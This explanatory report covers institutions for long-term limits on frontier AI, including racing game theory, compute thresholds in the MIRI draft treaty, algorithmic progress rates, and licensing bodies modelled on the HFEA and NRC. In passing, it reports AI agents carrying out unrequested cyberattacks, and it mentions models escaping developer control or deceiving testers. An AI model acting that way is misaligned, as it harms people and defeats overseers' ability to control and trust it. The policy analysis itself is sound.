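# Institutions for long-term, coordinated limits on dangerous technology development

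## What sustained restraint is and why it would need standing bodies

Technological restraint means not developing a technology one could develop, or developing it more slowly or only under certain conditions. Governments, companies and scientists have practised it with nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and human cloning, with uneven results. It became a serious question for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, in 2026, when the heads of leading developers began to argue publicly for a slower pace. Most of the arguments rest on a worry that developers might be unable to control superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

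A restraint regime is the set of rules and standing bodies that several actors use to jointly limit the development of a technology over time. Standing bodies keep their staff and powers between crises, unlike a conference that disbands after reaching an agreement. It is debatable whether restraint needs such bodies, since some of it has happened without any institution. The answer depends largely on how many actors have to hold back and for how long.

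### One actor, several actors, several years

An actor can slow down alone. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in his own name, describes two ways to do this. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", using the months of its advantage for safety work without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race and let the others pass. Both options are attractive because they don't need anyone else's consent. But burning a lead gives a developer only as much extra time as it is ahead, and dropping out does not remove the danger from those still racing.

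ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not learn so closely from American models and methods. The article concludes that the United States could slow down by itself and probably stay ahead, because its followers would slow down too. That is a serious argument against waiting for a treaty, though it works best for a slowdown of months. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. Over that span, a rival that keeps working will catch up even if it has no one to copy.

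Several actors can also slow down together, through a mutual promise, a law or a treaty. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about doing this inside one country, where a state can already bind all the companies. No such authority exists between countries, and he doubts it would be wise to create one with a state's monopoly on force.

Keeping a joint limit in force for years is harder still, because governments change, new developers appear, and the technology advances. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved roughly every eight months because of better algorithms. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, but notes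 that automated research could speed it up. Either way, a fixed limit on computing power grows weaker each year that nobody revises it. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold a limit for a few years, perhaps a fair bit longer, but is much more doubtful about decades.

### Why a country might wait if its rival waits

Carlsmith uses illustrative figures to describe two rival countries that could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and the rival leads whatever survives. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the surviving order lies somewhere between one your country leads and one the rival leads.

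If the rival is going to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, because you lower the risk by ten percentage points and get the world order you prefer. If the rival is going to wait, you may do better to wait as well, because rushing would now raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to wander off. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had waited.

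On the same figures, which of the two games a government is in depends on how much it values a world led by its rival. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world led by its own country at 1, a world led by the rival at L, and a shared world halfway between L and 1. If the rival waits, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + L)/2 and rushing is worth 0.5, so waiting is better when L is above about 0.11. A government that thinks a rival-led world would be hardly better than extinction is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it accepts all the risk figures.

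Trust enters the sum as well. Let p be the chance that the rival is really waiting, and assume that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Then:

- waiting is worth 0.9p(1 + L)/2 + 0.4(1 − p)L
- rushing is worth 0.5p + (1 − p)(0.25 + 0.2L)

With L at 0.5, a government should wait if it puts p above roughly 46%. The threshold rises to 84% if L is 0.2. Verification, the procedures one party uses to gain confidence that another is keeping the rules, therefore matters even when both governments intend to comply. Each may race only because it cannot see that the other has stopped.

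Carlsmith argues that people who assume a prisoner's dilemma can bring about the race they expect. He also acknowledges a case that fits neither game, in which a government that does not believe in the risk would race regardless and would not want a joint slowdown even if offered one. An inspectorate would not help until someone changed that government's mind or its incentives.

### Restraint without institutions

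*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists cases in which valuable technologies were given up or held back, contrary to the common claim that this never happens. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, and countries did not need to negotiate with one another to reach that position. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

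Nobody knows how many cases of restraint there have been. Weapons that armies built and used appear in history books, but those that committees turned down are recorded only in footnotes or closed archives, so counting from memory makes restraint look rarer than it was. Anyone who searches for restraint will also find projects that ended because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or a mistaken belief that they could never work, and from a distance these look much like decisions of conscience. The known cases are enough to refute the claim that technologies are inevitable, but they do not yield a success rate, because technologies that nobody built are hard to count.

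Restraint is easy when almost nobody wants to do the thing in question. Grace's extreme example is the whole world coordinating on not eating sand. If every developer were convinced that superintelligence would kill its makers, restraint in AI might need little more than that belief. Past restraint was also easier where a project was expected to make no profit until the very end, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public felt disgust. Frontier AI has these features weakly or not at all. Companies earn money from each successive model, and several of them are racing.

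### What becomes of a promise

The best-known voluntary pause in science concerned recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to settle how work could resume. Grace notes that the moratorium gave way to continuing guidelines that prohibited some experiments. Asilomar is often cited as proof that scientists can govern themselves, which they did for a matter of months. The rules lasted because a government agency that could withhold money then took over. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976, applied them to the research it paid for, and loosened them as evidence of safety came in.

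A more recent appeal concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Immune systems might fail to recognise these cells. In December 2024 a group of scientists writing in the journal *Science* called for nobody to make them. The scientists thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away, so agreeing meant giving up little at the time. The appeal did not set up a body with the power to inspect laboratories if that changes.

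Waiting costs AI companies money now. Anthropic had pledged in its own safety policy to pause development if its safeguards fell short, and in February 2026 it removed that pledge, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but left open when to use them.

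On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two, well spent on safety work, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by the count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Financial Express, *'We must slow the pace'*, 2026).

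Both companies then slowed some of their work. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It later complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That unknown is p in the sum above, and OpenAI had no way to estimate it. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Lifland ran the delay through his group's forecasting model and found that it pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or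 three days, a figure he considers slightly too low. This is only one group's model, but the result suggests that a pause's length can be a poor measure of its effect.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains more bluntly that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger is hostile to the company but accepts that it probably did delay something, since its share prospectus mentioned the delay and false statements there carry legal risk. The objection holds even if Anthropic acted in good faith, because outsiders can't tell a sincere pause from a staged one.

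By the end of November the two companies had reached different conclusions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the line. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation requiring testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on using AI to build better AI. He still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed.

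Even companies that wanted only a private agreement might need a government's help to make one. Felstead (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, warned that antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause.

### Six jobs

If several countries agreed to hold back development for years, someone would have to do the following work for as long as the agreement lasted.

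1. Set the limits. A developer has to be able to tell beforehand which side of the line its next project falls on. Some proposals, such as the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt further progress outright, while others would let it continue in stages.
2. License. A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before an activity begins, and the body that grants it can attach conditions or withdraw it. Carlsmith would have developers submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the specific activity is acceptably safe.
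3. Verify, so that no party has to take another's calendar on trust.
4. Enforce. This covers violations by members and also the handling of hold-outs, the countries that stay outside.
5. Revise. Better algorithms call for tighter limits, and good safety results for looser ones. Delay has a price as well, since it postpones whatever benefits safe AI would bring, including protection against other dangers. Carlsmith therefore objects to demanding something like formal proof of safety before anyone may proceed.
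6. Settle disputes. Two governments can both be sincere and still disagree about whether a training run broke the rules or an inspector asked for too much. Without a forum, each is judge in its own case, and the easiest remedy is to leave.

A conference could do the first job once, but that job recurs with every revision, and the others recur at unpredictable times. Several organisations could share the jobs, which is one protection against the concentration of power that worries many critics of restraint. A regulator also does not have to own what it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them. Keeping regulator and developer separate is harder between rival states, because a safety case may contain a developer's most valuable secrets. Carlsmith expects that Washington would assume any Chinese member of an international review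 body was passing them to Beijing.

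## Choosing what to limit and where to set the limit

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. In 1974 the Americans and the Soviets agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, a figure that left less room for argument than a word like "large" would have. Both treaties limited explosions, which the other side had some chance of measuring, rather than the arsenals that posed the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both as precedents for the MIRI draft.

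A restraint regime for AI faces a similar choice. It could limit the inputs to development (chips and computation), what finished systems can do, the research behind them, or their use. The danger comes from what the systems can do, which is hard to know in time.

### Four things to limit

Computation is the easiest to measure. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total FLOP used to train an AI roughly indicates how capable it will be. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Developers can estimate before training whether the rule will cover them. Chips are also physical objects that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%, and only one firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The researchers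 think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

But computation is only a proxy. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report the objection that the link between computation and capability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes how developers could get around a threshold with better algorithms or with distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A threshold on training can also miss gains from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. And it treats a large model built for a harmless purpose the same as a dangerous one unless somebody grants an exemption.

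Limiting capabilities directly would avoid restricting harmless models. Scher and colleagues would prefer this approach, but nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. The body enforcing the limit would therefore learn that a developer had exceeded it only after the system existed. Tests of the finished system are also weak. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly and that testers can't anticipate every dangerous ability. The British government's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

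Regulators also need to be able to interpret test results. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon. He suggests tests that would settle the matter, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to the model could make a bioweapon. Such a trial would be persuasive, but a licensing body could hardly run one for every new model.

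Limits on deployment apply to the release or use of a system. A body can see what companies sell and order them to withdraw a service. It can't easily see what a developer does with an unreleased system inside its own data centres, including using it to build the next one. It also can't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) are already on the internet. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so inspectors could block training but still allow models to run by requiring slow cables. Inspectors have no similar way to tell dangerous uses from benign ones. Deployment limits also affect the public most directly, because people lose a service they may have found useful.

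Research is the hardest to observe. A monitoring body can track publications, grant applications and job changes, but a few people working on ordinary computers leave little trace. Carlsmith thinks a determined government could deter most forbidden research at home, as governments already do with chemical and biological weapons. He is much less confident that one country could rule out a secret, state-backed effort in another, and the surveillance needed for high confidence frightens him. Research limits could also stop the most useful work, because methods that improve a dangerous general-purpose AI often improve other AI systems too.

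### The numbers in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft relies mainly on computation and adds research limits to keep the computation limits from failing. Its main thresholds are:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** training is illegal.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** training needs approval beforehand and monitoring while it runs.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** training needs no permission.
- **Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training:** further training of an existing model is illegal.
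- **More than 16 H100-equivalents:** a connected cluster of this size may operate only in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia.

The ban starts slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues did not expect models below the ban to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous and that their numbers are guesses. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had seemed harmless so far, and hobbyists are unlikely to use that much by accident.

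The post-training cap deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from running these models but feasible to stop them from modifying the models heavily. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, regardless of how its owner describes it.

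In the middle band, a developer must submit its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an official whitelist. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The draft also allows exemptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, some of which could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

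The chip limit fits these compute thresholds. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. On optimistic but realistic assumptions, someone with an undeclared cluster of that size would take 7.3 days to reach the monitored band at 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

All of this depends on a judgment Scher and colleagues made in August 2025, that the AIs of the day were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much just by running. They write that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, a regime has to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more invasive measures. If Amodei is right that AI is already helping to build its successors, negotiators can no longer assume that the draft's lighter treatment of use is enough.

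### Why the draft restricts research

The draft restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for more efficient chips. A technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or allowed under monitoring. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

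Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue for it mainly because AI improves through both computation and algorithms, so limiting only one lets AI keep improving through the other. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they don't think anyone should monitor those even if it were possible. Progress also comes in jumps, which could undermine the agreement with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Finally, an approach other than today's deep learning might need so few chips that counting them would be pointless.

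A limit on computation may not slow research much by itself, even though researchers need chips for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation that went into developing each. Half of them would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which is half of what the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Barnett also co-wrote the draft, so this is not independent support, but it is the most direct evidence on the point.

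*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to think small-scale research is less threatening than that. Most of the measured efficiency gains came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of the switch grew with scale. Ten years of progress might have improved efficiency only 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, but more than 3,000-fold for one of about 10^22. So a cap could leave researchers free to invent things while preventing them from getting the full benefit, but it would have to be very tight. The MIRI draft permits runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, well into the range where the gains were large.

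Deciding which applications to permit is harder. The transformer came out of work on machine translation, which in 2017 looked like a particular application, so an official applying the draft's exemption at the time might well have approved the work.

### A broader cap and a conditional one

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP, two years before the MIRI draft, but with regulation starting at 10^21. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The two bans differ slightly because Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft counts either 16-bit equivalents or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Negotiators would have to agree on how to count, since developers can save effort by training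 with less precise arithmetic.

Miotti's ban also covers possession and use. Read literally, it would make dozens of existing models illegal, including copies on people's own machines. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by capping modifications instead. Miotti's ban separately prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the computation involved, but does not say how anyone would test for them. It does not limit research. Instead, governments would review the thresholds at least once a year, because dangerous systems are expected to need less computation over time.

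Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which crossing the compute threshold triggers an audit instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This would stop fewer useful projects than either ban, but it relies most heavily on evaluations, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as immature. Poor tests will hold up harmless projects if developers must show that a system is safe, as Miotti has argued elsewhere they should, and will let dangerous projects through if the institutes must show that it is dangerous.

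Other proposals and laws set widely different thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10^26. That reporting threshold is a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Better measurement alone would not close the gap, because the gap also reflects how much risk each side will accept while nobody knows where the danger begins.

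### How fast a limit wears out

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year. To keep that capability out of reach, a ban's threshold must fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^24 / r^t FLOP after t years. The threshold reaches 10^22 FLOP when r^t equals 100, or t = ln 100 / ln r.

Nobody knows r. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold across three families of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true value is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure. It measures how quickly developers find ways to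 match an existing model's capabilities with less compute. A weighted average of its data gives sixtyfold, and the median gives sixteenfold. It forecasts about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Equivalent of the 10^24 ban after one year | Years until the ban must fall to 10^22 | Years until one H100 does the work of 16 |
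|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20× | 5.0 × 10^22 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

At 10^22 FLOP, the ban's threshold would equal the level below which the MIRI draft requires no permission, and there would be no monitored band between them. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in about a week. A small, undeclared cluster could then produce in a week what would have taken it two years when the agreement began.

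Carlsmith uses the same calculation, at about 2.8-fold a year, to estimate that an actor with 10% of a paused leader's computation would take a little over two years to catch up. The halving time he cites has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which would give a range of about 1.4 to 3.9 years.

Inspectors would also have to find ever smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if the computation a model needs falls threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 by 2024. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably find a data centre of the larger size but might not find one of the smaller size. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that limits based on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to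 train a catastrophically dangerous model.

All these rates are open to doubt because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and models can do well on benchmarks without being equally good at real work. Epoch AI's reviewer, Anson Ho, reports a criticism that one of his own papers may have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times. He also thinks much of algorithmic progress comes from better data, including distillation. In one early case, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's abilities for 3% of the computation, not counting the computation used to train the original. Under a ban on large training runs, developers could still distill the many large models that already exist. This should help them match those models with less computation, but would not by itself take them further.

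These estimates also all come from a period when researchers could work and publish freely and companies were spending more on computation each year. Nobody has measured progress under research limits. A ban at 10^24 FLOP could stay at that level if the limits worked perfectly, but if they failed and progress continued at sixtyfold a year, the ban would be almost useless by the first meeting of a yearly review like Miotti's.

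A body would therefore need to measure the rate itself. The monitored band in the MIRI draft is partly meant for this. If inspectors test models trained with similar amounts of computation each year and the models keep improving, algorithms or data are getting better despite the restrictions, and the improvement gives some idea of how far the limit has to fall. This method can't detect progress that a secret project doesn't share.

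## Setting up a national licensing authority

When a project crosses the threshold for needing permission, somebody has to review the developer's application and decide whether to approve it. Most of that work would fall to national bodies, since only a state can fine a company or shut its data centre. Carlsmith argues that if a company's mistake could kill everyone, its safety case should be at least as detailed as those in nuclear power or commercial flight. Going ahead should be illegal until a neutral third party certifies that the project meets clear standards.

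Britain has licensed embryo research under a statute since 1991, and the United States has had a separate nuclear regulator since 1975. Together they have faced most of the choices that an AI authority would face.

### Britain's embryo authority

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed such a body in 1984. Two medical organisations ran a voluntary licensing scheme from 1985 while politicians argued. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the HFEA opened the following year.

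Parliament kept control of the most contentious decision, how long a human embryo may be grown in a laboratory. The limit is 14 days, or the first visible sign of a body axis if that comes sooner. Anyone who exceeds it faces up to ten years in prison. The HFEA cannot license exceptions. It can recommend a longer limit, but only Parliament can adopt one.

Within the limit, the HFEA licenses research project by project. Applicants must show that their work serves a purpose listed in the Act and that it needs human embryos. Outside scientists review the application, inspectors visit the laboratory, and a committee decides. A research licence lasts at most three years.

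The health secretary appoints the HFEA's members. Doctors and embryo researchers must be in the minority and cannot serve as chair or deputy chair. The HFEA therefore relies largely on reviewers for expertise, while lay people hold most of the votes. It has fewer than a hundred staff and is funded mainly by fees from fertility clinics. Embryo researchers pay it very little, so it has no financial reason to please them.

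In September 2015 the biologist Kathy Niakan, of the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA for permission to edit genes in donated embryos. The HFEA agreed in February 2016, on condition that she first get approval from a research ethics committee. Putting an edited embryo into a woman remained illegal.

An AI regulator would have a harder job than the HFEA. Few laboratories do embryo research, and none makes large profits from it. For the HFEA's first 25 years, nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days, so the limit barely restricted scientists. But the arrangement has lasted for 35 years. Legislators set the limit on a question that divided the country, and a small office handles individual cases within it.

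### America's nuclear regulator

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. By the early 1970s, critics thought it was too lenient with the reactors it wanted built. This is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry or state it is meant to regulate. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

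Five commissioners run the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with no more than three from one party. In 2025 it had roughly 2,800 staff and a budget a little under $1 billion, most of which it recovered from the industry. It charged applicants slightly over $300 an hour.

The NRC's critics say that its licensing takes too long and costs too much. NuScale, which designed a small reactor, said it had spent over $500 million preparing its application. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed the NRC up. As POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) recounts, the order noted that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that only two new ones had entered commercial operation since then. It suggested that hourly fees and long reviews served to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power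 development".

The NRC is only part of the explanation. Those two reactors are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where licensing took just under four years and the first reactor then took more than eleven years to reach commercial operation. The project cost over $30 billion. Cheap gas and the accident at Three Mile Island also discouraged utilities from building reactors.

Trump gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. He also told it to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, which partly reverses the separation of 1974. A year later, the NRC reported that it had granted the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and renewed 18 operating licences. One renewal took less than 12 months, a record. In October 2026 it set time limits for contested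 hearings, where members of the public can challenge an application. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives the limits as 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity. Such hearings had often taken years. They will now start before the staff finish their technical review.

The NRC is losing staff faster than normal, and the White House plans to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the most senior staff were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. Applicants may now reuse test data from the Energy and Defense Departments' own reactor programmes. Opponents fear that this lets work by departments that promote reactors replace independent review. The NRC says that it will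 still review every application independently and that its safety standards have not changed.

Decisions are faster after a year, but it will take far longer to see whether they are worse. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a decline in the quality of reviews might not show for decades.

### From the trigger to the decision

Legislators have to choose what triggers a licence requirement. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, described in their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that would require a licence for advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. Anthropic would add a test of company size. According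 to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind a bill Anthropic has drafted applies only to developers of very large models that each year earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

A size threshold exempts universities and start-ups, which partly answers the complaint that licensing protects incumbents. But it would also miss a small company that used better algorithms to match the results of much larger spending. Deciding who sets the threshold involves a similar trade-off. Lobbyists find it hard to change a threshold written into statute without anyone noticing, but it becomes outdated as algorithms improve. An agency could keep revising it, though legislators would then be letting that agency decide who needs a license at all.

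Once a developer applies, someone has to pay for the review. Charging applicants by the hour spares taxpayers, but it gives the agency no reason to hurry and is hardest on small applicants. General taxation avoids both problems but leaves the agency dependent on whoever writes the budget. A levy that rose with the amount of training computation would put most of the cost on the largest developers, for whom even a fee of several million dollars would be minor. However, the authority's funding would then depend on a few companies continuing to train large models, which a policy of restraint might require them to stop doing.

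The safety case is the main part of a license application, and the law has to specify who must prove what. The NRC puts the burden on the applicant. In January 2022 it rejected the reactor company Oklo's application for lack of information, without having to show that the reactor was dangerous. Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, officials could block a model only if they could foresee an imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

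The burden of proof can decide whether a project is approved. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as a project would do good, so the project is worth approving only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the best available tests can only narrow that chance to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. With this evidence, the authority must refuse the project if the developer has to prove it safe, but allow it if the government has to prove it dangerous. The evidence on frontier AI is likely to be about this vague for some time.

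Putting the burden on developers therefore comes close to a ban until the science improves. That suits people who want a halt, but others may prefer a sliding scale, with light requirements just above the threshold and the full burden on projects well beyond anything yet built. The NRC's newest licensing route is flexible in a different way, letting applicants propose their own measures of risk and show how their design meets them (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). This works for reactors because engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve will fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI that might deceive its testers, so a developer that chose its own measures might choose ones that miss the danger.

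Someone other than the applicant has to check the case, but the people best able to do so mostly work for AI companies, at salaries that governments rarely match. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to please the company. A similar conflict arose in aviation when the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later named conflicts of interest in that arrangement among the failures behind the crashes. An AI authority could reduce the conflict and still use outside experts by collecting the money from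 companies and choosing the evaluators itself.

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the authority misses it. At the HFEA and the NRC, applicants cannot proceed until they receive approval. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, lets a company begin clinical trials of a new drug 30 days after filing unless the agency objects. Automatic approval protects applicants from a backlog, but an overloaded office would then approve projects that nobody had read, and companies could overload it on purpose. Trump's nuclear order is less drastic. As POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) notes, it enforces the deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover, so a late decision costs the agency money but does not license the reactor. However, if the agency is late because it is short of staff, the penalty leaves it with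 less money to hire more.

The severity of a backlog depends on the threshold. With a threshold at 10^24 FLOP, dozens of existing models would have needed a licence, and an authority that spent 18 months on each would need many reviewers. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the computation needed to match a given model would also fall about thirtyfold during such a review. A restraint regime is meant to cause some delay, and developers can plan around a wait of known length, but an unpredictable queue builds support for abolishing the authority.

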